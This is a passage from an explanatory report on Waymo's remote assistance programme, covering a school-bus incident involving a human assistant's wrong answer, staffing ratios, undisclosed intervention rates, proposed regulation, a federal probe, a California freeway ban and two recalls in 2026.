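The navigator in Just Ask could recover from a wrong direction at its next step, but a car cannot undo passing a school bus. The school bus case is closer to the irreversible mistakes that Plaut and colleagues analyse, though it violates their assumption that the mentor is almost always safe.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that doubt seems fair. It also raises the possibility that the assistant had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is about 0.15 seconds each way, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A human mistake is at least as plausible, and better connections would not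 prevent it.

One case can't show how often assistants are wrong, and Waymo has not published an error rate. The company measures assistants' accuracy and speed, and after a mistake it withdraws an assistant's certification until they have retrained. In 2025 it had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme.

### Staffing figures and the position in late 2026

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, but the actual ratio is lower because not all the cars are on the road at once. Waymo declined to give the actual ratio at the San Francisco hearing two weeks later. Around half of its assistants work in the Philippines.

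According to the same post, the fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. Even an assistant who never paused would therefore have less than two minutes per ride on average. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but it would be enough to answer several questions per ride if each answer took a few seconds.

The public doesn't know how often driverless cars ask people for help. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. The researchers in earlier sections could report questions per episode because they ran the experiments, but here the public depends on what the operators disclose.

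No trial has compared similar cars driving with and without remote help, either. Waymo reports in its letter that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. But this figure covers the cars and assistants together, so it can't show how much the assistants contributed.

After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Markey's office announced legislation that would cover where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies have to report. The office's 2026 report found no federal standards for any of these.

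By November 2026, the federal road safety regulator was examining whether a Waymo software update from late 2025 had failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The investigation concerns the cars' behaviour in general, and only the January case includes a documented wrong answer from an assistant.

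California also barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways that month, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding up traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo's own example of when a car should ask for help was an unusual arrangement of cones. Kelety's report doesn't mention remote staff, so the cars in the construction zone may or may not have asked. If they didn't, they were confident and wrong, and more assistants would have made no difference. If they did, the answers failed to keep them out.

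On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. An officer's signal to go may be valid for only a few seconds, whereas a simulated oracle's directions stay correct until the navigator has carried them out.
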